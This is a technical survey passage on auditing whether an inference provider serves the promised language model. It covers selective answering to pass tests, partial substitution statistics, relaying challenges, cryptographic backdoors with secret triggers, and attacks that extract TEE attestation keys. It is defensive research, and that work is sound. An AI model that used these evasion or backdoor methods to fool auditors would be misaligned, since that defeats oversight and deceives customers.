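A server passes a challenge if its reply is consistent with the reference model. To conclude from a pass that customers are getting that model, the verifier has to assume that the server handles their requests the same way it handles the challenge, that no other machine supplied the reply, that nothing has changed since the challenge, and that the reference is the right model. A dishonest provider can pass if any of these assumptions is false.

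### Saving the promised model for tests

With selective answering, the provider keeps a copy of the promised model for requests that look like tests and answers all others with a substitute. This is easy when the test prompts are known. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) describes a provider that compares incoming prompts with public benchmark questions and common questions about a model's identity. When a prompt matches, the provider returns the promised model's answer, either newly computed or stored, and can attach that model's token probabilities. An auditor who sends a thousand questions from a public benchmark then learns only how the server handles that benchmark.

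If the questions never change, the provider may not need the promised model to pass. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites GhostPrint, a demonstration that fine-tuning can make a weaker model pass fingerprint tests.

The obvious remedy is to write new challenges that resemble ordinary requests, as PublicCheck does for images. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, using questions about obscure numerical facts. The auditor gets the developer's API to propose questions, asks each one again under different settings, and keeps those that always get the same answer. The answer can be wrong. If a model always gives a hill's height as 1,412 metres when it is really 1,380, a substitute is unlikely to repeat the mistake. Four reference models matched their own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those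 answers 44% to 79% of the time.

In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, this method caught all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model. It raised no false alarms in 46 trials with the genuine model, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 6%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of collecting reference answers. When Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, seven gave answers inconsistent with their references.

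Keeping the questions private stops a reseller from preparing answers in advance, but the reseller may still recognise them as a test, since few customers ask for the heights of hundreds of hills. Fang and colleagues do not claim that their method protects against a reseller that recognises every probe.

### What the 2025 audit study tried

Cai and colleagues tested the methods available to an outside auditor, mostly against 8-bit copies of open models. They first trained classifiers to tell each of four models from its 8-bit copy by writing style, using 10,000 training answers per version. Accuracy on new answers was between 48.7% and 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% when telling unrelated models apart and 80% when telling larger and smaller models from one family apart.

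Asking the models to identify themselves worked no better. Over 500 attempts per model, the answers identified the model's family and developer but did not reliably identify its size or precision. Using a system prompt to tell other models they were Llama also sharply reduced the test's accuracy, although some replies contradicted the prompt.

Benchmark scores barely distinguished the larger models from their copies. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On the science questions in GPQA, the copy scored higher, 33.2% to 29.6%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can also blame a lower score on that setting.

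Exact matching failed for the opposite reason. At temperature 0, commercial hosts' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model, so an auditor who required identical text would have accused every host.

Cai and colleagues also ran Model Equality Testing, which detected 8-bit copies of the smaller models less than 20% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report similarly weak results for 8-bit copies.

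Token probabilities give the auditor a number to compare at every position, not just a word. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 62% and the server reports 48%, the auditor has evidence of a difference even if both choose that token. Cai and colleagues consider comparing probabilities the best of the software methods. However, they found small differences between honest set-ups with different software or GPUs, and they report no detection rate for substitute models. The auditor also needs a copy of the reference model and a provider that discloses the probabilities. Of the 11 providers Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned none: Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon's Bedrock and Nebius.

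Full lists of logits would reveal more. A model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden state of $d$ numbers by a fixed matrix, so all its logit vectors lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. From enough of these vectors, an auditor can work out $d$ and identify the space, which differs from model to model. An adapter that doesn't change the final matrix wouldn't change this space, so the method can miss some fine-tuning. No well-known provider returns full lists, and several restricted related features after researchers showed how to use them to reconstruct the lists.

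### Replacing only some requests

A provider can weaken a statistical test by mixing genuine answers with substitutes. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, Model Equality Testing initially worked better on 70-billion-parameter models, but when only 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of the model, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

The sharp fall follows from the mathematics of the test. Let $P$ be the distribution of the promised model's answers, $R$ the substitute's, and $q$ the fraction of requests that the provider replaces. Customers then receive answers from

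$$Q = (1-q)P + qR = P + q(R-P).$$

The mixture's difference from $P$ is proportional to $q$, and the test's discrepancy is quadratic in that difference, so the discrepancy is proportional to $q^2$. At $q = 20\%$, it is only 4% of its value under full replacement. If full replacement gave a discrepancy of 6, this mixture would give 0.24, which is hard to distinguish from random variation.

Checks that can judge answers one at a time do better. The earlier formula assumed that one reply is always enough to recognise a substitute. If a check does so only with probability $d$, and never flags a genuine answer, it catches the provider with probability $qd$. If the checks are independent and the provider doesn't recognise them, $n$ checks all miss with probability

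$$(1-qd)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of detection, this has to be at most 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-qd)} \approx \frac{3}{qd}.$$

If the provider replaces 1% of requests ($q = 1\%$), the 299 checks calculated earlier are enough only if a check always catches a replaced answer ($d = 1$), and the verifier needs 598 if it catches half of them ($d = 0.5$). Subtle changes take far more checks. IMMACULATE caught as few as 1.3% of answers from 8-bit copies, and at that rate the verifier would need about 23,000.

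False alarms further increase the number of checks needed. If each check also flags 1% of genuine answers, 299 checks of an honest server produce about three flags, while a server that replaces 1% of requests produces about six even when $d = 1$. To distinguish the two servers with 5% error in each direction, the verifier needs roughly 1,650 checks and should raise an alarm only at 24 flags or more.

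IRIS, the method of Zhang, Zhang and Qin, uses such counts to estimate the fraction replaced. It asks for random digits or short random strings, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. A reply counts as a "tell" if the promised model would rarely produce it. If the promised model produces tells at rate $a$, the substitute at rate $b$, and the endpoint at rate $f$, the estimated fraction is

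$$\hat q = \frac{f-a}{b-a}.$$

With $a = 2\%$, $b = 80\%$ and $f = 10\%$, the estimate is 8/78, or about 10%. The auditor can't measure $b$ without knowing the likely substitute. In tests with commercial models, IRIS detected a 30% replacement 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that its probes could distinguish clearly enough. In simulations of KBF, the best result was 95% detection when the reseller replaced 15% of requests. Neither result shows that an auditor can find a provider that replaces 1% of requests.

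The independence assumption is easy to violate. KBF puts up to ten questions in one request, and a reseller that chooses a model for each request sends all ten to the same one. If a verifier packs 299 questions into 30 such requests, it makes only 30 independent checks of the routing. At $q = 1\%$, the chance of reaching the substitute at least once is then 26%, compared with 95% for 299 independent checks. Fang and colleagues allow for this by counting each request as a single observation when they test for partial replacement.

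### When the server recognises challenges

Recognition breaks the formula because $q$ then describes customers' requests but not the challenges. Suppose the server recognises a share $r$ of the challenges and always answers those with the promised model. The probability that all $n$ checks miss becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-r)qd\bigr)^n.$$

At $q = 1\%$ and $d = 1$, a server that recognises 80% of the challenges reduces the detection rate of 299 checks from 95% to 45%. If it recognises all of them ($r = 1$), the detection rate is zero however many checks the verifier sends. The verifier usually can't measure $r$, so it can't tell whether a clean record gives 95% confidence or none. An estimate of the replaced fraction fails in the same way, because a provider that replaces 30% of customers' requests but no challenges appears to replace nothing.

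Challenges drawn from the same distribution as customers' requests avoid this problem, because any routing rule the provider uses affects both equally. If it sends requests that look like tests to the promised model, the same share of customers' requests goes there too. The account, timing and format have to match as well as the text. IRIS probes match poorly, since few customers repeatedly ask for random digits.

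A customer can make its challenges closely match its real requests by checking a random sample of those requests, if it has some way to judge the answers afterwards. Having the server commit to its computation first, as in the random audits of past answers described above, goes further because the sample is chosen only after the server answers.

### Forwarding the challenge to an honest copy

A reseller without the promised model can forward a challenge to the developer's API and return the reply. The reply is fresh and correct, but the verifier can't tell which machine produced it. Any challenge whose answer depends only on the model, including one that uses border inputs, has this weakness.

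If the reseller forwards every request, customers get the promised model, although their data goes to a company they may not have approved. The reseller deceives customers about the model when it forwards only the requests it suspects are tests, so challenges that resemble ordinary requests are the main defence here too.

Response times do little to reveal forwarding over the internet. Forwarding might add 50 milliseconds to an answer that takes five seconds, and ordinary changes in server load can easily hide that delay. The verifier could instead ask for a signature from the hardware that ran the model, but an attacker may be able to relay the signature too.

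### Timing and memory challenges

A stricter kind of challenge is meant to use so much of a machine's time or memory that the machine has no room for anything else. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes one designed for Nvidia's A100 at a time when GPUs had little support for trusted execution. The verifier sends the GPU a small program and random values. The program computes a checksum of its own code in an order that depends on those values, and keeps all the GPU's processors busy while it runs. An attacker who altered the program would have to do extra work to produce the right checksum, and the verifier would notice the delay.

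The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and Ivanov and colleagues set the limit only slightly higher, at 0.4964. When they added one no-op instruction to the program's loop, the shortest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. They did not achieve this precision with the full design, which includes self-modifying code to stop an attacker from running an altered program while computing the checksum over an intact copy. That version used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, which leaves some capacity for an attacker to use.

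A customer can't reliably measure a difference of 2.5 milliseconds over the internet, so SAGE puts the verifier on the same machine as the GPU, inside an enclave protected by SGX, Intel's trusted execution technology. The customer has to trust the enclave, so the scheme still needs trusted hardware in the host computer, though not in the GPU. The checksum also covers only half a megabyte of code and filler data, not the model's weights. After a successful check, however, the enclave sets up a channel that it can use to send weights and data to the GPU.

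*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether an outsider can infer how a GPU is being used without trusting any of its hardware. Three of its four challenges are computing puzzles, which take longer to solve when a language model is running on the same GPU. In the fourth, which tests memory, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, then sends a nonce at an unpredictable time. The GPU has to return a hash that depends on both the nonce and the stored data. If it had moved the data to the host computer's memory, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B forced some of the data out of GPU memory and visibly slowed the reply.

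A verifier could adapt this idea by using the promised weights in place of the random data. A 35-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 70 GB of the memory on an 80 GB GPU. A 4-bit copy needs another 17.5 GB, so the GPU can't hold both. If the server has to answer a challenge in less time than it would need to reload the weights, it can't use that GPU both to keep the promised model ready for challenges and to serve customers from the copy.

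A provider can pass the test by answering challenges on a separate GPU. Suppose it needs 100 GPUs to serve the promised model but only 50 to serve a cheaper copy. It can reserve one more for challenges and still use 49% fewer GPUs than it should. Monfared and colleagues use tiny rounding differences to identify the type of GPU, but these don't distinguish one H100 from another, and they explicitly accept outsourcing to an identical GPU in their threat model. That may be reasonable for checking whether someone is using computing power, but it leaves the main attack open when a verifier wants to know which model serves customers.

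Challenging all 100 GPUs at once would make cheating harder, since the provider would need 100 GPUs holding the promised weights. But the verifier would have to know how many GPUs serve the customers and that each reply came from a different one, and an API usually reveals neither. A large cloud company also has many other machines of the same type, some of them idle, while a small host with two servers may have no spare machines. Memory challenges are therefore weakest against the providers with the most hardware. Monfared and colleagues describe even their single-GPU measurements as statistical signals, not proof of correct execution, and they haven't measured the error rates.

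### Changing the model after the check

A correct reply is evidence about the server at only one moment, and the provider can load another model immediately afterwards. SAGE closes this gap for a single program by having the checking code start it directly, before other software can run. The verifier has to repeat the check before the next program. An API that runs continuously has no such starting point, so the verifier has to keep checking.

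A provider that swaps in a substitute model on a regular schedule can pass checks made at a fixed hour, but checks at random times soon catch it. Suppose the provider uses the substitute for eight hours every night. If a check always detects the substitute when it is running, one check a day at a random time has a one-in-three chance of catching the provider, and seven days of checks catch it with probability $1-(2/3)^7$, or about 94%.

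The distribution of waiting times between challenges also affects how well a server can predict the next one. Monfared and colleagues draw each waiting time uniformly from 0 to 120 seconds, so after 110 seconds without a challenge, the server can predict that one will come within 10 seconds. Exponentially distributed waiting times would prevent such predictions, because the chance of a challenge in the next second stays the same however long the server has waited. Monfared and colleagues saw no practical advantage in this for their memory test, but it could help more against a provider that switches models between checks.

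### Backdoors with a secret trigger

Even perfectly disguised challenges can miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model may answer every ordinary query correctly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan-approval model. For a fee, the company could tell applicants how to guarantee approval by slightly changing their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

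Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company holds a secret key for signing messages and builds the corresponding signature check into the model. The model treats one part of every input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the original model does. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce one.

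This result limits challenge-based attestation because a verifier can't find any input on which the clean reference model and the backdoored model differ, even if it can query both as often as is feasible with inputs of its choice. The proof assumes that the verifier runs in polynomial time and that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on their existence. However, the construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who can inspect the model's code and weights, and comparing the hash of the served weights with that of the clean weights would also expose the change.

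The second construction withstands inspection of the weights, but only for a much narrower class of models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that generates one layer of a small network at random and trains only the next layer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another simple type of network under a different hardness assumption. They prove neither result for large language models, whose training also adjusts the weights that were initially random.

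A proof of correct training does not rule out these backdoors unless the verifier supplies the random numbers or obtains proof that they were random, because those numbers are all the attacker changes. Further training may not remove the backdoors, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary gradient-based training leaves unchanged. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the results can neutralise a trigger that depends on very small changes, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger to survive it.

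Backdoors planted by poisoning the training data can't have the same cryptographic protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the trigger rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported the argument. But the defender needs the model's weights and examples of the trigger, and API customers normally have neither. The result also doesn't cover providers that edit the weights directly, and it doesn't address how to discover that a backdoor exists.

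### An untrustworthy reference

A verifier can also run a sound comparison against the wrong reference. Fang and colleagues assume that the reseller can't control the API that supplies the reference answers. This is reasonable when the developer runs that API and the reseller is under suspicion, but it doesn't hold when the developer is the party being checked. The route to the reference also matters. Fang and colleagues bought their reference answers through the marketplace OpenRouter, and they fixed the provider and disabled fallback routing to make sure the answers always came from the same host.

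When hosts disagree, the choice of reference can determine which host looks dishonest. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found significant differences in 14, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level software. A verifier who used one host's answers as the reference would have flagged most of the others, and a quantised reference could make a full-precision host look dishonest.

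For open models, the verifier can avoid this by generating reference answers from the published weights at the agreed precision. For closed models, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash and checking that the hash never changes. This would reveal an undisclosed update, but it wouldn't show that the file is the model an auditor tested unless the auditor had published that model's hash.

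## Checking an attestation from trusted hardware

Selective answering works because the provider controls the program that decides how to treat each request. Trusted hardware lets a customer check which program is running before sending it anything. If that program can load only the reference model and cannot pass requests to another model, the provider gains nothing by recognising a test.

### What the processor signs

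Cloud hosts usually divide a physical server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read and change their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading or changing it, though the host can still stop the machine. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a matching mode that extends the protection to the chip that runs the model.

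As the machine starts, each component is hashed before it runs, and the results go into registers that software can extend but not overwrite. If a register holds $R$ and the next component is $x$, the new value is

$$R' = H(R \,\|\, H(x)),$$

where $H$ is a hash function. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded, so a malicious component can't erase the record of its own loading.

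When a verifier asks for evidence, the hardware signs the register values together with a short field that the software inside the machine can fill in. On TDX this field holds 64 bytes, the length of a SHA-512 hash. The software can fill it with a hash of the verifier's nonce and an encryption key, so that the signature covers both.

### One verification, step by step

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that works this way. The company's Model Vault Encrypted runs a model on servers reserved for one customer, in confidential virtual machines with an NVIDIA GPU. The customer runs a small program, the proxy, between its own software and the vault. If the vault uses AMD processors, the proxy goes through these steps:

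1. It sends a fresh nonce and asks for the vault's public encryption key.
2. The vault returns the key with signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU. The evidence contains the nonce.
3. The proxy checks the CPU's signature against AMD's certificates and submits the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. NVIDIA compares the GPU's firmware and driver with its own reference values and signs the verdict.
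4. The proxy checks that debugging is off and that the firmware's security versions meet a set minimum. (Firmware is the built-in software that controls the hardware.)
5. It compares the software measurements with a published list of approved values.
6. It confirms that the signed evidence covers the public encryption key.
7. It encrypts the customer's request with that key and sends it. If any check has failed, it refuses to connect.

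The certificates in step 3 form a chain. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a key specific to this processor, which signs the evidence. A host can't get its own key accepted because it can't produce AMD's signature. However, a genuine processor can run a machine in debug mode, which lets the host inspect it, or use firmware with known flaws. The signature would still be valid in either case, so the proxy has to check for both separately.

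The comparison in step 5 is only as reliable as the list of approved values. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains what each register covers. One records the start-up instructions for the kernel, the core of the operating system. These instructions include the root hash of the read-only file system, so a single register value identifies the contents of every file on it. Cohere publishes the approved values in signed releases and records each release in a public log. Its software is open source and builds reproducibly, so a customer can compile the source code and check that the result matches the published values. If customers couldn't do this, a match would show only that the server runs software Cohere approved.

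Step 6 protects against relayed evidence. Suppose a reseller with no protected hardware forwards the customer's nonce to a genuine vault and returns the vault's evidence, planning to answer the customer's requests with a cheap model. If the reseller replaces the vault's public key with its own, step 6 fails. If it passes on the genuine key, the customer encrypts every request with a key whose private half exists only inside the vault. The reseller can deliver those requests but can't read or answer them.

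Customers lose this protection if they leave the checking to someone else. Cohere's web application shows a green shield for a verified vault, but Cohere warns that nothing ties the display to the customer's own connection. Cohere also hosts a proxy for demonstrations, according to its usage guide, but customers who use it are trusting Cohere to check its own service.

If the vault uses Intel processors, Intel does more of the checking. Its attestation service exchanges a nonce with the vault, examines the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks the token but sends no nonce of its own, so a valid token shows that the vault passed Intel's check recently, but not that it answered this customer's challenge. Outdated firmware also produces only a warning in this setup, so customers with sensitive work have to read the warnings themselves.

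### Weights that load after the machine starts

Cohere's list of measured components includes the firmware, the operating system and the inference software, but not the model's weights. The measured file system may contain the weights, or measured software may check them. A customer who needs evidence about the weights should ask which is the case.

An ordinary launch measurement omits the weights because the server reads them from disk after it starts. A dishonest server could start the approved software, load a 4-bit copy of the model and produce the same measurements as an honest server.

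The measurement has to cover the expected hash of the weights and the code that checks the weights against it. If that code is correct and the inference program can't bypass it, any weights the server loads from that disk must be the right ones.

Tinfoil (2026) describes how its own open-source tool, Modelwrap, does this. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4 KB blocks, builds a Merkle tree over them and outputs the root hash. Tinfoil puts this hash into the kernel's start-up instructions, which the launch measurement covers. Whenever the inference program reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data.

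Each 4 KB block of the tree holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so the tree increases the size of the image by

$$\frac{1}{128}+\frac{1}{128^2}+\cdots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%,$$

which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements. For 140 GB of weights there are about 34 million data blocks. Four levels of hashes are enough to cover them, since $128^4$ is about 268 million, and checking one block takes at most five hash calculations. In Tinfoil's tests, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with these checks, so a one-minute load would take almost two. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the checks no longer slow the server down.

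Tinfoil checks every read because the host controls the disk, and a malicious hypervisor could change the file between a one-time check and a later read. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a simpler design, in which a loader compares the downloaded files with hashes in the attested software image before the inference program can start. This is safe if the checked files stay in protected memory until the program loads them. The system keeps its temporary files in memory instead of on the host's disk, so it meets this condition if those files include the weights.

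Some inference programs can lower the weights' precision while loading them, after the weight file has passed its check, so the measurement must also cover the program's start-up options. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure* includes the start-up commands in the attested configuration, so a verifier can read them to see whether they request such a conversion.

Measured software can check the GPU in the same way. On Tinfoil's servers, the CPU side examines the GPU's evidence during start-up and aborts if the check fails. A customer who verifies the CPU's evidence therefore indirectly verifies the GPU too.

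Anyone can run Modelwrap on an open model and compare the root hash with the one in the evidence. For a closed model, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how to protect the developer when someone else runs the servers. The developer distributes encrypted weights, and a key-release service gives the key only to software that presents acceptable evidence. A host that never holds the decrypted weights can't make its own fine-tuned or quantised copy, but it can still serve an entirely different model to customers who don't check.

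### Evidence about a single answer

A customer who verifies the connection knows which software will receive the next request, but an auditor who examines an answer months later needs a record that links that answer to a model.

PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, creates such records for inference and for the steps that produce a model. A confidential virtual machine hashes the inputs, runs the operation, hashes the outputs and adds the GPU's evidence, and the hardware then signs the result. Records for different steps can form a chain. One might show that model B came from fine-tuning model A, another that C is a quantised copy of B, and another that C produced a given answer. The auditor matches the hashes without seeing the weights or the training data.

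Training data can be too large for protected memory, and training software usually reads the examples in random order, which would change an ordinary hash. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which combines the hashes of individual examples so that order doesn't matter. In a toy version, if three examples hash to 17, 5 and 30, the combined hash is their sum, 52, in any order. Altering an example almost always changes the sum. Real schemes use numbers large enough that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same result.

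In Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt, the program inside the TEE creates a signing key, has the hardware attest to the key, and uses it to sign each receipt. A receipt is usually smaller than 1 KB. The format is not a standard. The IETF lists the July 5, 2026 version as work in progress, and that version expires on January 6, 2027.

A valid signature on a receipt proves only that someone with the key signed it. The verifier also has to obtain the hardware evidence, find the same key in it and compare the receipt's measurements with those the hardware signed. On TDX, the receipt may omit the registers that identify the application. A verifier who compares only the values present could accept a receipt from the wrong software, so the draft requires verifiers to reject receipts that lack the registers they need.

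The receipt covers only the CPU's evidence, although the GPU does nearly all the computation for a large language model. Under the draft, no one may present a receipt as proof that the GPU was in confidential mode. Start-up code like Tinfoil's could fill this gap, but the verifier would then rely on an inspection of that code. The hardware evidence also usually dates from when the program started, so it can be linked to an answer given weeks later only if the program has behaved correctly since then.

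Schnabl and colleagues add an audit result to the record. The auditor's test and the provider's model run together in a TEE, which publishes a signed record of the score and the hashes of the model and the test. When the provider later loads a model to serve customers, the TEE rejects it if its hash doesn't match the recorded one. Each answer comes with evidence linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit score.

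The design also allows a provider to have a quantised copy audited and then serve the full model, with signed evidence that the copy was made from it. This evidence doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit original scored 58.9%, though they also ran with different context sizes. A customer who cares about the audited behaviour should ask for an audit of the exact version in use.

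### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution technology, which forced them to run the model on a CPU. They measured these speeds and prices:

| Set-up | Precision | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 CPU cores | 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine with 4 CPU cores | 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 |
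| Ordinary machine with 8 CPU cores | 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, no enclave | 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, but it cost about twice as much because it needed a larger rented machine. Doing without a GPU added more to the cost. The paper gives the overhead compared with a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure is for the ordinary four-core machine. The enclave's price works out at about 48 times the GPU's. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version with a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they didn't build one.

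Overheads measured on confidential GPUs look much lower, but they exclude the overhead of turning on confidential mode. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that PAL\*M adds less than 11% to common operations on an H100, and their stated goal is low overhead relative to confidential computing on the same system. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure*, recording every disclosure of user data lengthened an average task by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, compared with a system that already ran in confidential mode. A customer therefore can't use either figure to predict how much more a protected server will cost than an ordinary one.

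How much confidential mode slows a server should depend heavily on how the server uses the GPU. The CPU and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, which slows the server most when it moves large amounts of data back and forth. A model that fits in GPU memory needs to cross this link only once, when it loads. The slowdown also depends on the software. The disclosure experiment used a modified version of vLLM, a common inference program, with changes intended to speed up text generation in confidential mode. A customer can measure the slowdown by running the same model and workload with the mode on and off.

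### Trusting the chip, the firmware and the code

All this evidence depends on secret keys staying inside the hardware. Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its attestation keys. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that TEE.fail, which uses equipment that costs less than $1,000, also affects TDX and SEV-SNP on newer systems and breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

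Intel (2025) replied to TEE.fail that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope, as it had with the two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

Someone with an extracted key can sign false evidence about the software and weights, with the right nonce and an encryption key of their choice. That evidence can pass every check above until the chip vendor revokes the extracted key. The owner of the servers has the easiest access to the hardware, and may be the party the customer suspects. A model company that rents servers from a large cloud company would need help from someone in the data centre to extract a key, but customers of a model company that owns its servers have to trust it not to tamper with them.

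Among the published designs, Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, while Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that require deep physical access as a remaining risk. Schnabl and colleagues counted on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. Since TEE.fail, that assumption no longer holds for TDX and SEV-SNP, which the paper proposes as alternatives to Nitro.

A firmware flaw can be as serious as a physical attack, without anyone opening the machine. Tom's Hardware describes one, called Fabricked, that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports on AMD systems. Unlike the memory attacks, Fabricked falls within AMD's threat model. Requiring a minimum firmware version keeps out machines that lack the fix for a known flaw, as long as someone raises the minimum after each fix. Vendors also sometimes fix flaws outside their stated scope.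 AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates for an attack that requires physical access.

Someone also has to read the code, because a measurement identifies software without showing what it does. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure* points out that a confidential virtual machine does not by itself restrict network traffic. An approved program could therefore send easy-looking requests to a cheaper model on another server, and its measurements would still match the approved list. NVIDIA advises that high-assurance deployments may need a source review or an outside audit. Cohere publishes its code but notes that some firmware from chip vendors and cloud platforms is closed source. Attestation can confirm the version of that firmware, but customers can't inspect its source code.

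### Proving where a machine is

Because physical access is dangerous, a customer may want to know whether a server is in a guarded data centre or in somebody's workshop. The steps above show only that requests reach a genuine attested machine, which could be anywhere.

Proposals to prove a machine's location rely on the speed of light. If a signal takes time $t$ to reach a machine and return, the distance to the machine is at most

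$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A round trip of 4 milliseconds means that the machine is no more than 600 km away. The host can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so it can make the machine seem farther away but not nearer. Any time spent computing the reply loosens the limit. If the machine takes 10 milliseconds to sign its answer, that alone adds 1,500 km.

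The embassy design mentioned earlier would combine such measurements with protection against forwarding. The embassy is a trusted program that runs beside the model's software inside the TEE. It exchanges signals with servers at known places to estimate its position. When a request arrives, the embassy cuts the model's software off from the network before releasing the second key needed to read the request. The software must commit to a hash of its answer before the embassy reconnects it, so it can't get the answer from another computer. A customer needs to inspect only the embassy's code to rely on this. The customer would still need a check on the weights, because the isolated software could be running any model that fits on the machine.

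Signal delays can show which region a machine is in, but not which building. They also don't help once someone has extracted the machine's key, because that person can sign a false location as well as a false measurement. An inspector could instead record the identity numbers of the processors in a guarded data centre, and customers could accept evidence only from those processors. This would exclude keys extracted from machines elsewhere, but customers would have to trust the inspector and the data centre's security.

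### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation can show that a server runs particular weights, but not that those weights are safe. Schnabl and colleagues tested a quantised model in the enclave, and it gave toxic output in 2.4% of the cases in one safety benchmark. Their system would correctly certify both that score and that a server runs this model. The people who choose the test have to decide whether the score is acceptable and whether the benchmark covers the risks a customer cares about.

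The evidence also covers only the settings that the measured software fixes. If the operator can change the system prompt or the reasoning effort while the server is running, the measurements will still match after the change. A customer who cares about these settings should check that the measured configuration fixes them or that each answer's record includes them.

A valid attestation for one endpoint does not cover another with the same model name. A company might offer a model through an attested service and also serve a quantised copy through an ordinary API. Customers who reach the model through a reseller may have no attested connection.

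An attested endpoint can help to test an ordinary one. If its attestation evidence covers the right weights, it can supply the independent reference answers that customers of a closed model usually lack. The verifier can then compare the two endpoints' answers with a test such as Model Equality Testing, though the ordinary endpoint may still detect the challenges.

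## Checking a cryptographic proof of inference

Hardware attestation depends on a secret key inside a chip, so the customer has to trust the chip's maker and everyone who can physically reach the machine. A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require that trust. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights. For a given request and answer, it then produces a proof file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. If the check passes, the committed weights produce that answer for that request, unless someone has broken the cryptography or the checking program has a bug. The verifier doesn't need to rerun the model or have a copy of the weights.

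### Checking a product without recomputing it

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and in the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a product with a random vector. Suppose a server multiplies activations $X$ by weights $W$ and returns $Y$:

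$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier picks a random vector, say $r = (3, 2)$, and compares $Yr$ with $X(Wr)$. Here $Wr = (27, 37)$, so $X(Wr) = (101, 229)$. The product $Yr$ is also $(101, 229)$, so the server passes. If the server had returned 51 instead of 50, $Yr$ would be $(101, 231)$ and the check would fail.

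The server has to return $Y$ before it learns $r$. If it knew $r$ would be $(3, 2)$, it could replace the bottom row of $Y$ with $(45, 47)$, and the second entry of $Yr$ would still be 229. The sampled trace checks described earlier require the same order.

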